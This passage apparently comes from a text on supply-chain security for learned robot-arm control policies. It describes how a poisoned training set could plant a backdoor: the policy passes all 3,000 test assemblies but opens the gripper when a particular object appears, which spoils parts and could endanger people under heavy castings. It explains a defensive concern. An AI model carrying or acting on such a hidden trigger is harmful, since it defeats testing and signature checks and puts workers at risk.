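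The proposals would offer less protection if an adversary had poisoned the supplier's training data. The supplier would sign the new policy, and the arm would accept it because the signature is valid. The policy could complete all 3,000 test assemblies correctly and still open the gripper at the wrong moment when a particular object came into view. Dropping a connector that weighs a few grams would spoil a part. If the factory later used the same arm for heavy castings, the integrator would have to keep people's hands and feet out from under the load.
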